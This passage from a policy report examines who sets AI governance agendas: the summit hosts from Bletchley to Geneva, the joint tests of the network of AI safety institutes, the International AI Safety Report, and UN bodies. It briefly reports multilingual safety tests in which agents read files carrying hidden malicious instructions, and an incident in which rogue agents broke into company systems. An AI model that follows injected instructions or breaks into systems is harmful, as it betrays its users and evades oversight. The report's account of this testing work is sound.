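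In the TRIPS negotiations, countries with an early draft had an advantage. Developing countries delayed offering one partly out of weakness, but also by choice, because proposing a text would have conceded that patents belonged on the agenda. Once they lost that argument, they had little time left to influence the wording. A government that objects to an agenda item therefore takes a risk whether it drafts a text or refuses to.

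How the issue was defined had its clearest effect at Doha, where the declaration answered a specific question about what governments may do when people need medicines. At WIPO, supporters chose a word that everyone could accept, which helped them win a unanimous vote but left them no standard to hold anyone to afterwards.

Prices and cases that outsiders could check influenced governments more than other evidence did. The Development Agenda has never had comparable evidence, and its supporters' original plan for an independent evaluation office was dropped during the negotiations. The African Group now wants WIPO's director general to write the 20-year report, so even if members approve the report, WIPO would be reviewing itself.

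## Who chooses the themes of the AI summits?

The country that hosts an AI summit largely decides what it will be about. The summits have no charter, permanent staff or fixed membership. They also have no equivalent of the procedure at WIPO, where a government that wanted to change the programme could table a proposal that the other members had to answer.

### How a host builds an agenda

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how the themes are chosen. Its 30 authors, who include Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind, consulted organisers of the early summits. The host chooses the summit's title and scope, usually with advice from technical experts. It also draws up the guest list and decides what the summit should produce. Leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate the closing statement in advance, normally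 from a draft that the host's officials circulate. France and India also set up working groups to prepare the themes of their summits.

A summit host does not have to continue the previous host's agenda. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers and campaigners, criticises the series for lacking a central secretariat, an agenda lasting more than a year and a transparent way of choosing hosts. Civil society groups therefore learn late what a summit will cover and can only react. The choice of Geneva for 2027 illustrates the criticism about hosts. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), Switzerland prepared its offer in close collaboration with India, the host at the time, and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit.

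Velasco and colleagues think this freedom has helped the series, because leaders put more effort into a summit they can shape. They also expect it to scatter attention, and they propose splitting the meetings into two tracks. A core group would set the agenda on advanced AI and choose future hosts from its own members. Each host would run a second track on the public benefits of AI, with a longer guest list. The provisional core group has 16 members, selected by criteria such as a country's AI capabilities. None is in Africa or Latin America, although Britain invited Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda to the first summit. Switzerland is also missing, so under these rules it could not have bid to host the 2027 summit.

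### From Bletchley to Paris

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | UK | South Korea, with the UK | France, with India as co-chair | India |
| Stated themes | Safety of the most advanced models | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | AI in the general interest, including work and culture | "People, Planet, and Progress", in seven working themes |
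| Attendance | About 100 people | Largely the same governments; leaders met online | More than 1,000 people | 500,000 to 600,000 people |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | About 60 countries | 92 countries and international organisations |
| Risks in the final text | Misuse and loss of control, with possible "catastrophic" harm | "Severe" risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons | Inequality between countries; safety promises only "noted" | Unequal access; safety left to "industry-led voluntary measures" |

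Most of the attendance figures come from *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026). They measure different things, because Bletchley was a meeting of invited delegates, while New Delhi was open to the public and included a trade fair.

Britain set the narrowest scope. Before its summit, the UK government announced that it would focus on two dangers from the most advanced ("frontier") models: misuse, and loss of control over systems meant to follow human intentions. The programme added a discussion of sudden leaps in capability.

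Critics objected to the scope of the Bletchley summit as much as to its short guest list. Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at Cambridge, argued that it ignored harms people already faced. He described Cerrillos, a working-class district of Santiago, where residents were fighting a Google data centre that would have drawn 169 litres of water a second in an area of severe drought. Chile attended the summit, but a dispute about water did not obviously fit into a discussion of misuse and loss of control, and the Chilean government might not have raised it anyway.

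The American vice president, Kamala Harris, used a speech at the US embassy in London to call for action on "the full spectrum" of AI risks, Quartz reported. Delegates also discussed topics outside the British list. The chair's statement, which the UK government published afterwards, described misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as particularly pressing but also mentioned a substantive discussion of AI's wider effects on society. The narrow scope also had defenders. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged the summit a substantive contribution to global governance and noted how precisely Britain had defined its subject.

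South Korea widened the summit's title in 2024, but the safety part of the agenda became more specific. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk*, an essay hostile to the large technology companies, recalls an idea from Bletchley that governments should presume a model dangerous until it is proven safe. In Seoul, governments agreed instead to work on thresholds for severe risks, and 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The essay treats this as a retreat and says the state's duty to protect people from unsafe AI never returned to the agenda. That is too harsh, because a threshold is easier to check than a general presumption, though the Seoul thresholds covered only extreme dangers.

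The Paris summit's agenda moved further from Bletchley's. France ran parallel tracks on subjects such as the future of work and culture, and put people from outside government on a steering committee. Developing countries gained a promise to "narrow the inequalities" between countries and to help them build AI capacity, along with a larger role for the UN. The summit's statement gave safety less weight, merely noting the voluntary commitments that companies had already made. The United States and Britain did not sign it. Velasco and colleagues had warned before the meeting that such a wide agenda might draw the summits into disputes that had little to do with advanced AI, such as the regulation of social media.

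### New Delhi's seven themes

India had co-chaired the Paris summit, and a year later it became the first country in the Global South to host one. Its officials divided the agenda into seven themes, which they called chakras, and set up working groups to prepare them. A South Centre policy brief of May 2026 sets out what the New Delhi declaration offered under each:

| Theme | Main result |
|---|---|
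| Democratising AI resources | A charter on access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | A shared collection of successful uses of AI for others to copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | A shared collection of safety tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| AI for science | A network of scientific institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A voluntary platform for exchanging experience |
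| Human capital | Guiding principles on retraining workers |
| Resilient, innovative and efficient systems | Guiding principles, including on energy use |

Safety had been the whole subject at Bletchley but was now one of seven themes. Research ICT Africa (2026), a policy institute in Cape Town, published the programme before the summit with the theme listed as "Safe and Trusted AI", but the declaration had "secure and trusted AI". The change may mean little, though Britain had also replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its institute a year earlier.

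The South Centre sees the summit as proof that developing countries' needs can be at the heart of the global agenda. Hickok and colleagues also welcome the attention to computing power and local innovation, but they find that the declaration neglects human rights and provides no way to track whether anyone keeps its promises. The longer list of themes covered much that governments and companies wanted to build, but it still included little about what citizens could do when an AI system treated them unfairly.

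India's contribution is clearest in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Leading AI companies and Indian developers promised to help governments understand how people use AI, by supplying data that could inform policy, and to improve tests of how well models work in different languages, cultures and settings. The second promise addresses a deployment risk, because a company that tests its chatbot only in English will not find out that it misunderstands a patient who describes symptoms in Bhojpuri.

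These promises require less of companies than the Seoul ones did. In Seoul, companies promised not to release models whose risks passed a certain threshold, whereas in New Delhi they promised to run tests and share data. They decide which usage data to share, and they report progress through the G7's voluntary Hiroshima framework. Better tests in Indian languages are also useful to any company that wants Indian customers. Patients can benefit too from a model that understands Bhojpuri, so the commitments have some value, but the light requirements and the commercial benefit help explain why companies accepted them so readily.

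### Who got into the room

India opened its summit to far more people than earlier hosts had. It accredited sessions organised by civil society groups and put some on the official programme. But on the fourth day, when Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives, the organisers did not admit civil society. Hickok and colleagues write that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". They have a stake in the argument, because their organisations ran one of the largest side events, with more than 400 participants.

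Alanoca and Okolo report further complaints from Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office. She said the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. She made these points on the only all-women panel, which was held in a distant room in the last session of the last day.

Research ICT Africa's programme provides a rough check on the charge that such groups stayed at the edges. The institute listed six engagements, three in the official summit and three at side events in another building. The official ones were on the first and last days, and all began at half past four or later. One was a discussion of how to produce data for language models in local languages. Another was a roundtable on catastrophic risks and on research with both peaceful and military uses, which the institute considered underexplored in regional policy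 debates. One institute's schedule proves little about the whole summit, but it better fits the moderate form of the complaint, that civil society was on the programme but had no visible influence on the declaration. The roundtable also shows that some African organisations wanted more attention to model risk and did not see it as a distraction from development.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will hold the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, set the direction on 12 August 2026 and chose Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to oversee preparations. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) announces preparatory events and consultations called Road to Geneva and promises to leave room for new developments.

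Outsiders have had some chance to comment. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* describes a consultation that received 55 submissions and a roundtable whose moderators included two of the Swiss ambassadors involved. digitalswitzerland, an association that promotes the country's digital economy, expects to have more influence than that. Its *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva* calls the association's own action plan instrumental in shaping the agenda, though this may be partly self-promotion.

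Human rights have already become less prominent in the plans for the Geneva summit. In November 2025, Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025) named human rights and fundamental rights as a focus. Nine months later, the cabinet settled on two priorities, one of which was responsible use. Rights may well come up under that priority, but they no longer have their own heading, and neither do the needs of the Global South. Hickok and colleagues had feared that India's priorities would fade once the summit returned to Europe, where travel costs and visas also make it harder for people from poorer countries to attend.

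The Swiss government estimates that the main event of the 2027 Geneva summit will cost about 6 million francs, and it accepts sponsors. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council promises that sponsors' money will not affect the official agenda or the political results.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain, meanwhile, is preparing an agenda much closer to Bletchley's for another forum. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union, for 2027. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he would put AI at the top of its agenda and seek agreement on a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

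- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The main reason for the urgency is a letter that Burnham had received the day before from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute warned that companies are using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could exceed people's ability to oversee them. Because the institute tests advanced models, it was more likely to raise this danger than the accuracy of welfare systems in Nairobi or Dhaka. But the warning concerns every country, including those without such an institute. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other governments, which is the only part of the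 plan that resembles capacity-building.

AI companies were involved in the preparation. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the announcement. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which the prime minister says that his intervention came out of conversations with the laboratories, the institute and other leaders, and that some people in the laboratories thought governments needed to act. He presented the four principles as the start of a conversation. Liam Byrne, the MP who published the transcript, notes that they resemble the principles in a report his own committee had published two weeks earlier, so the companies were not the only source.

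### How much does the host really decide?

Each new host gave the summit a new title, and Velasco and colleagues conclude that the main focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. No company or large state stopped France from moving away from safety or India from adding six other subjects.

But companies can shape the words a host starts with. In July 2023 four leading AI developers founded an industry body and defined frontier models as those that exceed the most advanced ones then in existence, which excluded the products they were already selling. Two months later Britain renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it held a summit on frontier AI. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called the phrase a "moving-target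 term" that left existing models out of regulation. The order of events does not prove that the companies persuaded the government, which had its own reasons to worry about biological and cyber attacks.

Companies also control much of what a host can announce. Summits cannot bind anyone, so their most concrete results tend to be voluntary promises by companies, as in Seoul and New Delhi. A host that asked for something every company refused would have little to announce.

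Hosts want large states to sign the closing statement, so those states have more influence over its text than over the themes. The United States rejected the Paris statement but signed the New Delhi one, which refers to industry-led voluntary measures. China also signed the New Delhi statement. Bot Populi attributes India's caution to American pressure. In 2025 Washington threatened India with 50% tariffs and pressed it to give up taxes and data rules that affect American technology companies. That pressure was real, but India had also chosen voluntary standards over a comprehensive AI law at home, so it might have included the reference to voluntary measures anyway.

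The G20 is a harder test because consecutive hosts have opposite aims. The United States holds the presidency for 2026, and in September it asked members not to create any new bodies to govern AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended the meeting in person, and Elon Musk joined by video (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety. Later that month, Burnham used his first UN speech to call for global rules, an idea that Donald Trump rejected (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*).

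As host, Britain can put the compact on the agenda without Washington's approval, but the G20 works by consensus, so a single member can hold up its adoption. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, describes Burnham as caught between American reservations, Chinese ambitions and warnings from technology companies, while also facing disagreements inside his own government.

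The first sign will come later in December, when G20 leaders meet in Miami with the United States still chairing. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the meeting. Stan argues that an agreed sentence about international oversight is harder to undo than a speech. If the Miami communiqué discourages new oversight bodies, Britain will begin its year as host arguing against a text it has just endorsed.

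## Who decides which AI risks governments test and study?

Summit themes change with the host, but a smaller, more stable group does the technical work between summits. The ten members of the Network test AI models together and write guidance for other testers. Governments have also sponsored two scientific documents, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, which describe the dangers of advanced AI and the research needed to reduce them. The Network's work and these two documents largely determine which risks officials have evidence about.

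### How the Network got its ten members

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Union agreed to develop "an international network among key partners" in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The UK government said the network would link the publicly backed institutes that countries had created since the Bletchley summit.

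A day later, a much larger group, including ministers from Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed a different text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). These ministers took part in the summit's general declaration, but the plan for the Network belonged to the first group.

The Network's membership list changed before its first meeting. In September 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that Kenya would be the last initial member. Germany and Italy were no longer on the list, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Both still took part through the European Union, although France kept its own seat in addition to its EU representation.

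Kenya had not signed the founding statement, and neither Kenya nor Australia had made clear whether it would set up an institute, so having one was not a strict condition of membership. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, found no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible or how members took decisions. They thought the Network was better understood as a gathering than as an organisation. The wish for an African member probably helped Kenya, but without published criteria, outside governments cannot tell what they would have to do to join. India has had its own institute since 2025 but is still not a member.

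The United States hosted the International Network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, and became its first chair. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* lists three priority topics for that meeting: fake images and other synthetic content, testing foundation models (large models that companies build products on), and risk assessment. Britain took over the lead in December 2025 as Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The coordinator's work includes turning members' discussions into written guidance, which gives Britain influence over the drafting.

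Outside experts had expected these two countries to lead. CSIS, in a report funded by Microsoft, recommended giving more say to members that contribute more money, staff and expertise. Adan and colleagues proposed a small secretariat with permanent places, probably for Britain and the United States, and rotating places for others. Their plan had three tiers of membership and gave votes only to countries with established institutes. They also suggested admitting Chinese researchers or university centres to a lower tier, because the United States and its allies might refuse to work with the Chinese government.

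Both papers identify advantages in a larger Network. New members could notice dangers that the first ten missed, and a wider membership would give the Network more legitimacy. But each new member also takes up staff time, and some would have little technical expertise or weak cybersecurity, which is a serious problem for anyone handling details of unreleased models.

### What became of "inclusion"

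The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) adopted a mission statement in San Francisco with four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. For inclusion, the members planned to engage countries "in all regions of the world", rich and poor, and give them access to information and technical tools. They hoped this would help a wider range of people take part in AI safety. The members qualified all four priorities with "where appropriate".

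The Network's later documents treat the subject differently:

| Date | Document | What it covers | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Mission statement | Four priorities | One of the four: engage other countries and increase their capacity |
| December 2025 | Announcement of the new name | The science of measuring and evaluating AI | Not mentioned |
| February 2026 | List of agreed practices and open questions | Eight practices, five questions | The last practice: consider different languages and cultures when testing |
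| July 2026 | Best-practice guide | Automated tests of language models | Absent, apart from the word "languages" in the opening sentence |

In 2024, inclusion was about who takes part, but by February 2026 it had come to mean what tests should cover. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains the practice of considering languages and cultures in testing by noting that a model's safeguards may work differently depending on where people use it. This rule is useful and directly relevant to deployment risk, but the ten members could follow it fully without engaging any other country.

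*Best Practice* (2026), the first guide from the Network (now known by the initials NAAIMES), came out five months later without even the rule about languages. It advises outside evaluators on how to choose a test, run it and check the results, but not on testing in several languages, and its bibliography of 27 works omits the reports on the Network's own multilingual tests. It does advise evaluators to imitate the conditions in which people will use a model, and some readers might take that to include the languages those people speak, such as Kiswahili in Nairobi.

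The guide's narrow scope explains some of this. It covers only automated tests that already exist and leaves out six other kinds of evaluation, including attempts to break a model's safeguards and tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. According to the guide, the Network may cover these areas later. Members have also kept part of the 2024 promise without calling it inclusion. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, the two software tools the guide recommends, are free for anyone to use. But the aim of helping other countries build their own ability to test is gone.

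Neither Britain nor the United States gave a reason for dropping it. Britain presented the new name as a way to keep measurement up to date with the technology. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence" among the goals of CAISI, the American member. Those goals give the American government less reason to open the Network to all regions, though the Biden administration, which chaired the Network when it made the promise, had not invited China either.

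American influence is easier to see in the wording of the July guide, which takes its three design principles (comparability, realism and cost control) from a draft by CAISI and refers readers to that draft at nearly every stage. NIST had invited public comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, so writing to an American agency was probably the best chance for a government outside the Network to influence the international guide.

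Members also published papers on some of the open questions. France advised evaluators with limited resources to first ask which decision a test will inform, and for whom. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems in realistic conditions, which reflects deployment risk more closely than testing a model alone. Canada wrote about which details evaluators should withhold. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the next guidance will give particular attention to agents.

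### The joint tests

The Network's practical work has been more varied than its documents suggest. By mid-2025 members had run three joint tests, all involving languages other than English.

| Test | Led by | What members tested | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | General knowledge, invented answers, multilingual ability | Several |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan; UK for cybersecurity | Privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, attempts to bypass safeguards; cybersecurity | Ten, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu; some cybersecurity tests in Japanese and Korean |
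| July 2025 | Singapore; UK for cybersecurity | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information and fraud; cybersecurity | Nine, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu |

For the February 2025 test, members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English, gave them to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and had another model and human speakers judge the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, including in Japanese and Mandarin. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. In Kiswahili, Telugu and several other languages, a model sometimes warned the user but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

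The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reported that automatic scores looked roughly comparable across languages, but people who read the answers found discrepancies, especially in languages for which less training data may exist, such as Telugu and Farsi. A government that relied on the automatic scores would have underestimated the problem.

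The July 2025 test checked whether models behaved safely when they could use tools, for example to send an email or transfer money. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but required the agent to read a file or web page with a malicious instruction hidden in it. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, found that one model passed 46% of the leak and fraud tasks on average and the other 23%. The models did slightly better in English overall, but not consistently. The automatic judges' verdicts differed from people's in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the model and language, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

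These were small, exploratory tests. Each language had 156 tasks, some tools failed after translation, and members ran most tests only once. The paper on the tests says that the methods matter more than the scores. The July 2026 guide leaves out the paper's lesson about automatic judges. It recommends checking them against human judgments on a representative sample but does not say that the sample should cover each language.

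The choice of risks shows who had influence inside the Network. South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, listed multilingual and multicultural testing, harmfulness and bias, and cybersecurity among the candidates for the third test. The Network kept multilingual testing and cybersecurity but did not make bias a subject. Seah and colleagues say the two new risks were chosen because criminals already use AI to write fraudulent emails and people increasingly trust AI assistants with private information. Both dangers affect people in poor countries as well as rich ones. Kenya wrote ten of the roughly eighty fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. Most of the others came from public test sets, which members had to adapt because few existed for agents.

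The choice of languages depended on the staff available. Vij and colleagues explain that members' institutes had fluent speakers of all ten. The list included Farsi and Telugu, although neither Iran nor India belongs to the Network. Bengali and Hausa are widely spoken but were left out, and their speakers had no government in the Network to ask for them. Most test prompts were translations, so they reflected what the original writers, usually working in English, had thought dangerous. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting the prompts to each culture.

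### Why technical capacity works as agenda power

Singapore's part in these tests shows how a small state can influence an agenda. Its institute designed the multilingual tests, ran them on its own software, wrote the instructions for the human judges and led the analysis. Singapore had no more formal power than the other members, but it had staff and a working tool, and the whole group took up its interest in languages. A government without such an institute must rely on others to run any test it asks for.

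Resources are uneven even among the ten members. In 2024 CSIS put most members' budgets at around $10 million a year and Britain's at about $65 million. The more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff each. CSIS thought the United States, Britain and Singapore could take on greater responsibilities, while members such as Kenya and Australia contributed in more specialised ways. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), only three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the evaluations for the cybersecurity part of the third joint test.

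Donors' interests also influence which research gets funded. At San Francisco, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as images of child sexual abuse and fakes used in fraud. South Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years, and a fund set up by leading AI developers and philanthropists pledged $1 million. The largest first-year pledge, $3.8 million, came from the American aid agency USAID for safe AI in the countries where it worked, including capacity building. The US government closed the agency in July 2025, so its pledge is unlikely to have had much effect.

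Access to unreleased models is harder to obtain than money, because companies grant it voluntarily. By 2024 the American institute had promises of cooperation from all the leading developers. Such cooperation lets an institute learn about dangers before the public is exposed to them and tell other governments which ones deserve attention. Adan and colleagues saw a drawback for the remaining members, since a company may be less willing to give one institute access to its models if it knows the results will go to nine others.

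In 2026 Britain, the Network's coordinator, nearly lost advance access to the AI models it most wanted to study, and the Network had no rule that would have protected that access. In September the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, on the ground that the companies are American (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month. The Trump administration reversed its position in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

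Institutes can test open-weight models without a company's permission because anybody can download and run them. The first two joint tests used only such models. The AI Security Institute estimates that recent open models match the hacking abilities of closed ones released four to seven months earlier, so an institute without privileged access can study this danger only after it has appeared in closed models. Access alone does not guarantee good evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make evaluation results useful now that major companies have promised to give outside evaluators access.

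Finally, testers tend to study what they can measure. The July 2026 guide warns that automation can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable", meaning that evaluators drift towards questions a computer can mark. Hacking suits this kind of testing because a program either breaks into a system or fails. Finding out whether an AI system wrongly ended a widow's pension requires access to the welfare office's files, knowledge of local rules and perhaps an interview.

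Hacking gets so much attention partly because it is easy to measure and partly because the danger is real and recent. The White House finalised voluntary tests of hacking ability in August 2026, weeks after rogue agents had broken into companies' systems, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Concerns that lack either a recent incident or an existing test are at a disadvantage.

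### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley, and the signatories of the Network's Seoul founding statement said they would use it "to guide and align our respective policies". Bengio chairs the report, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

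For the 2025 edition of the report, 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated members of the advisory panel, and 96 experts contributed in all. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the nominating countries, so Africa had more voices on the panel than in the Network. But the panel comments on drafts that Bengio and a team of researchers write.

The list of risks became shorter between the two editions:

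| Type of risk | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons | Crime using AI-generated content, manipulation, cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunction | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Effects on society | Jobs, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

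Six subjects lost their own sections, including the global divide in AI research, which is perhaps the subject closest to the usual complaints of developing countries. Most of the dangers that interest security officials stayed. A new section covers the danger to human autonomy if people come to rely on AI instead of their own judgement.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, on the grounds that it had advanced especially fast and companies were deploying it widely. The report therefore leaves out simpler systems, such as a program that only scores welfare claims. The 2026 edition narrows the subject further to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. It cites the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments emphasised such risks, and says that the report should complement wider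 assessments of fairness, privacy and human rights, including the work of the UN's new Panel.

Dividing the topics among separate assessments makes sense if the others are equally good and officials read them. A report on everything would also be shallower and take longer to produce, and some topics the narrower report dropped already have large literatures. But the division came from the narrower report, and it leaves the harms that worry many developing countries to a newer body with a shorter record. At WIPO, development issues came to be left to a separate committee, which suggests that supporters of a broader agenda should watch how much influence each report has.

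### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus lists research that might reduce the risks the report describes. In April 2025 the Singapore government hosted a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from American and Chinese universities, leading AI companies and several governments' safety institutes. A planning committee that included Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University had prepared a draft based partly on the International AI Safety Report. Participants commented on it, and the organisers published the result in May as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

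The document sorts the research into three areas:

- Development: how to specify what an AI system should do, build it to behave that way and verify that it does.
- Assessment: how to measure a system's dangerous abilities, test for loss of control and forecast its effects.
- Control: how to monitor a system after release, intervene when it goes wrong and make society more resilient.

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities covers only technical research on general-purpose AI, and it emphasizes work that rivals could share. A company or country gives up little advantage by helping others verify that a model is safe, and an accident in one place could damage confidence in AI everywhere. This approach helped Chinese and American scientists agree on one list of priorities in 2025, when relations between Washington and Beijing were poor and the two governments belonged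 to no common safety network.

The same approach favours subjects that matter to countries with advanced AI developers, since the aim was to get those rivals to cooperate. Making models reliable in African languages or giving poor countries computing power would not reduce tension between the United States and China, and neither has its own heading. Parts of the list could still be useful in any country, including research on how to build systems that respect the wishes of many different groups and on better ways to follow a system's effects after release.

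The two documents are not fully independent. Bengio chaired the report and helped plan the consensus, which drew on the report. Their agreement on what matters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be. Agreement between American and Chinese researchers counts for more, because they had fewer reasons to defer to one another. No comparable group drawn mainly from countries without advanced AI developers helped choose the priorities.

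## Who sets the agenda at the United Nations?

The ten members of the Network decide among themselves what to test, whereas all 193 UN member states could bargain over the UN's agenda before the first meeting to discuss it. They settled it in the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, which created both the Panel and the Dialogue. A year earlier, governments had promised to create the two bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a UN framework for cooperation on digital technology.

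### Seven themes

Under Resolution 79/325, governments are to use the Dialogue to discuss AI governance so that AI can help meet the UN's development goals and close digital divides. Development therefore frames the whole seven-theme agenda, including the part about safety. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and the UN has published several of their drafts, which show what changed during the negotiations.

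| Theme in the final resolution | In the June 2025 draft | Session at Geneva, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Same | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| Capacity gaps, including access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing | Only the words "capacity gaps" | Bridging AI divides |
| Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | Same | AI opportunities and implications |
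| Compatibility of governance approaches | Same | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| Human rights | Same | Human rights |
| Transparency, accountability and human oversight | Nearly the same | Human rights |
| Open-source software, open data and open models | Absent | Bridging AI divides |

The two main changes favoured developing countries. By July, negotiators had expanded "capacity gaps" into a full clause and added the theme on open software and models, which countries can use without a foreign company's permission. The drafts do not show who asked for these changes. But the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that when the Assembly adopted the text, Iraq's delegate called robust capacity-building a core priority, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. In the TRIPS talks,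 by contrast, developing countries offered their own text only after the main drafts were circulating.

Iraq's delegate also said the group had shown "considerable flexibility", and other parts of the text did become weaker. The Dialogue gained subjects, but governments' duty to agree on them became lighter. The UN General Assembly's June 2025 draft reserved a chapter on AI governance in the Global Digital Compact's 2027 review. The July 2025 draft instead had governments negotiate a declaration on priority areas. The final resolution calls only for consultations "to agree on common understandings". Governments negotiate a declaration line by line and can later quote it to one another, while an understanding may be much looser.

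### What the Panel and the Dialogue must leave out

Military uses of AI are off the agenda of both the Panel and the Dialogue, and this exclusion widened during drafting. The June text only noted that the Compact concerned the non-military domain. In the next draft, negotiators added that the General Assembly resolution did not touch the development or use of AI for military purposes. The final version also limits "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to non-military matters, so the Panel cannot assess autonomous weapons.

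The UN's Advisory Body named access to computing power and the use of AI in armed conflict as subjects that were scarce on the main agendas because some regions were under-represented. The UN's universal forum took up computing power but excluded armed conflict. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres still used his opening speech in Geneva to renew his call for controls on autonomous weapons. Military uses are also hard to separate from civilian ones, since a model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital's defenders or an army's hackers.

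The Panel's mandate also limits it to summarising and analysing existing research, in one yearly report and in shorter briefs, and the report must be "non-prescriptive". Its co-chairs have declined to make any policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the evidence. Because the Panel works from existing research, it will have more to report on subjects that scientists have already studied heavily. Within these limits it chooses its own subjects, and its planned briefs cover child safety, the environment and how well existing rules work.

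### Forty names and one vote

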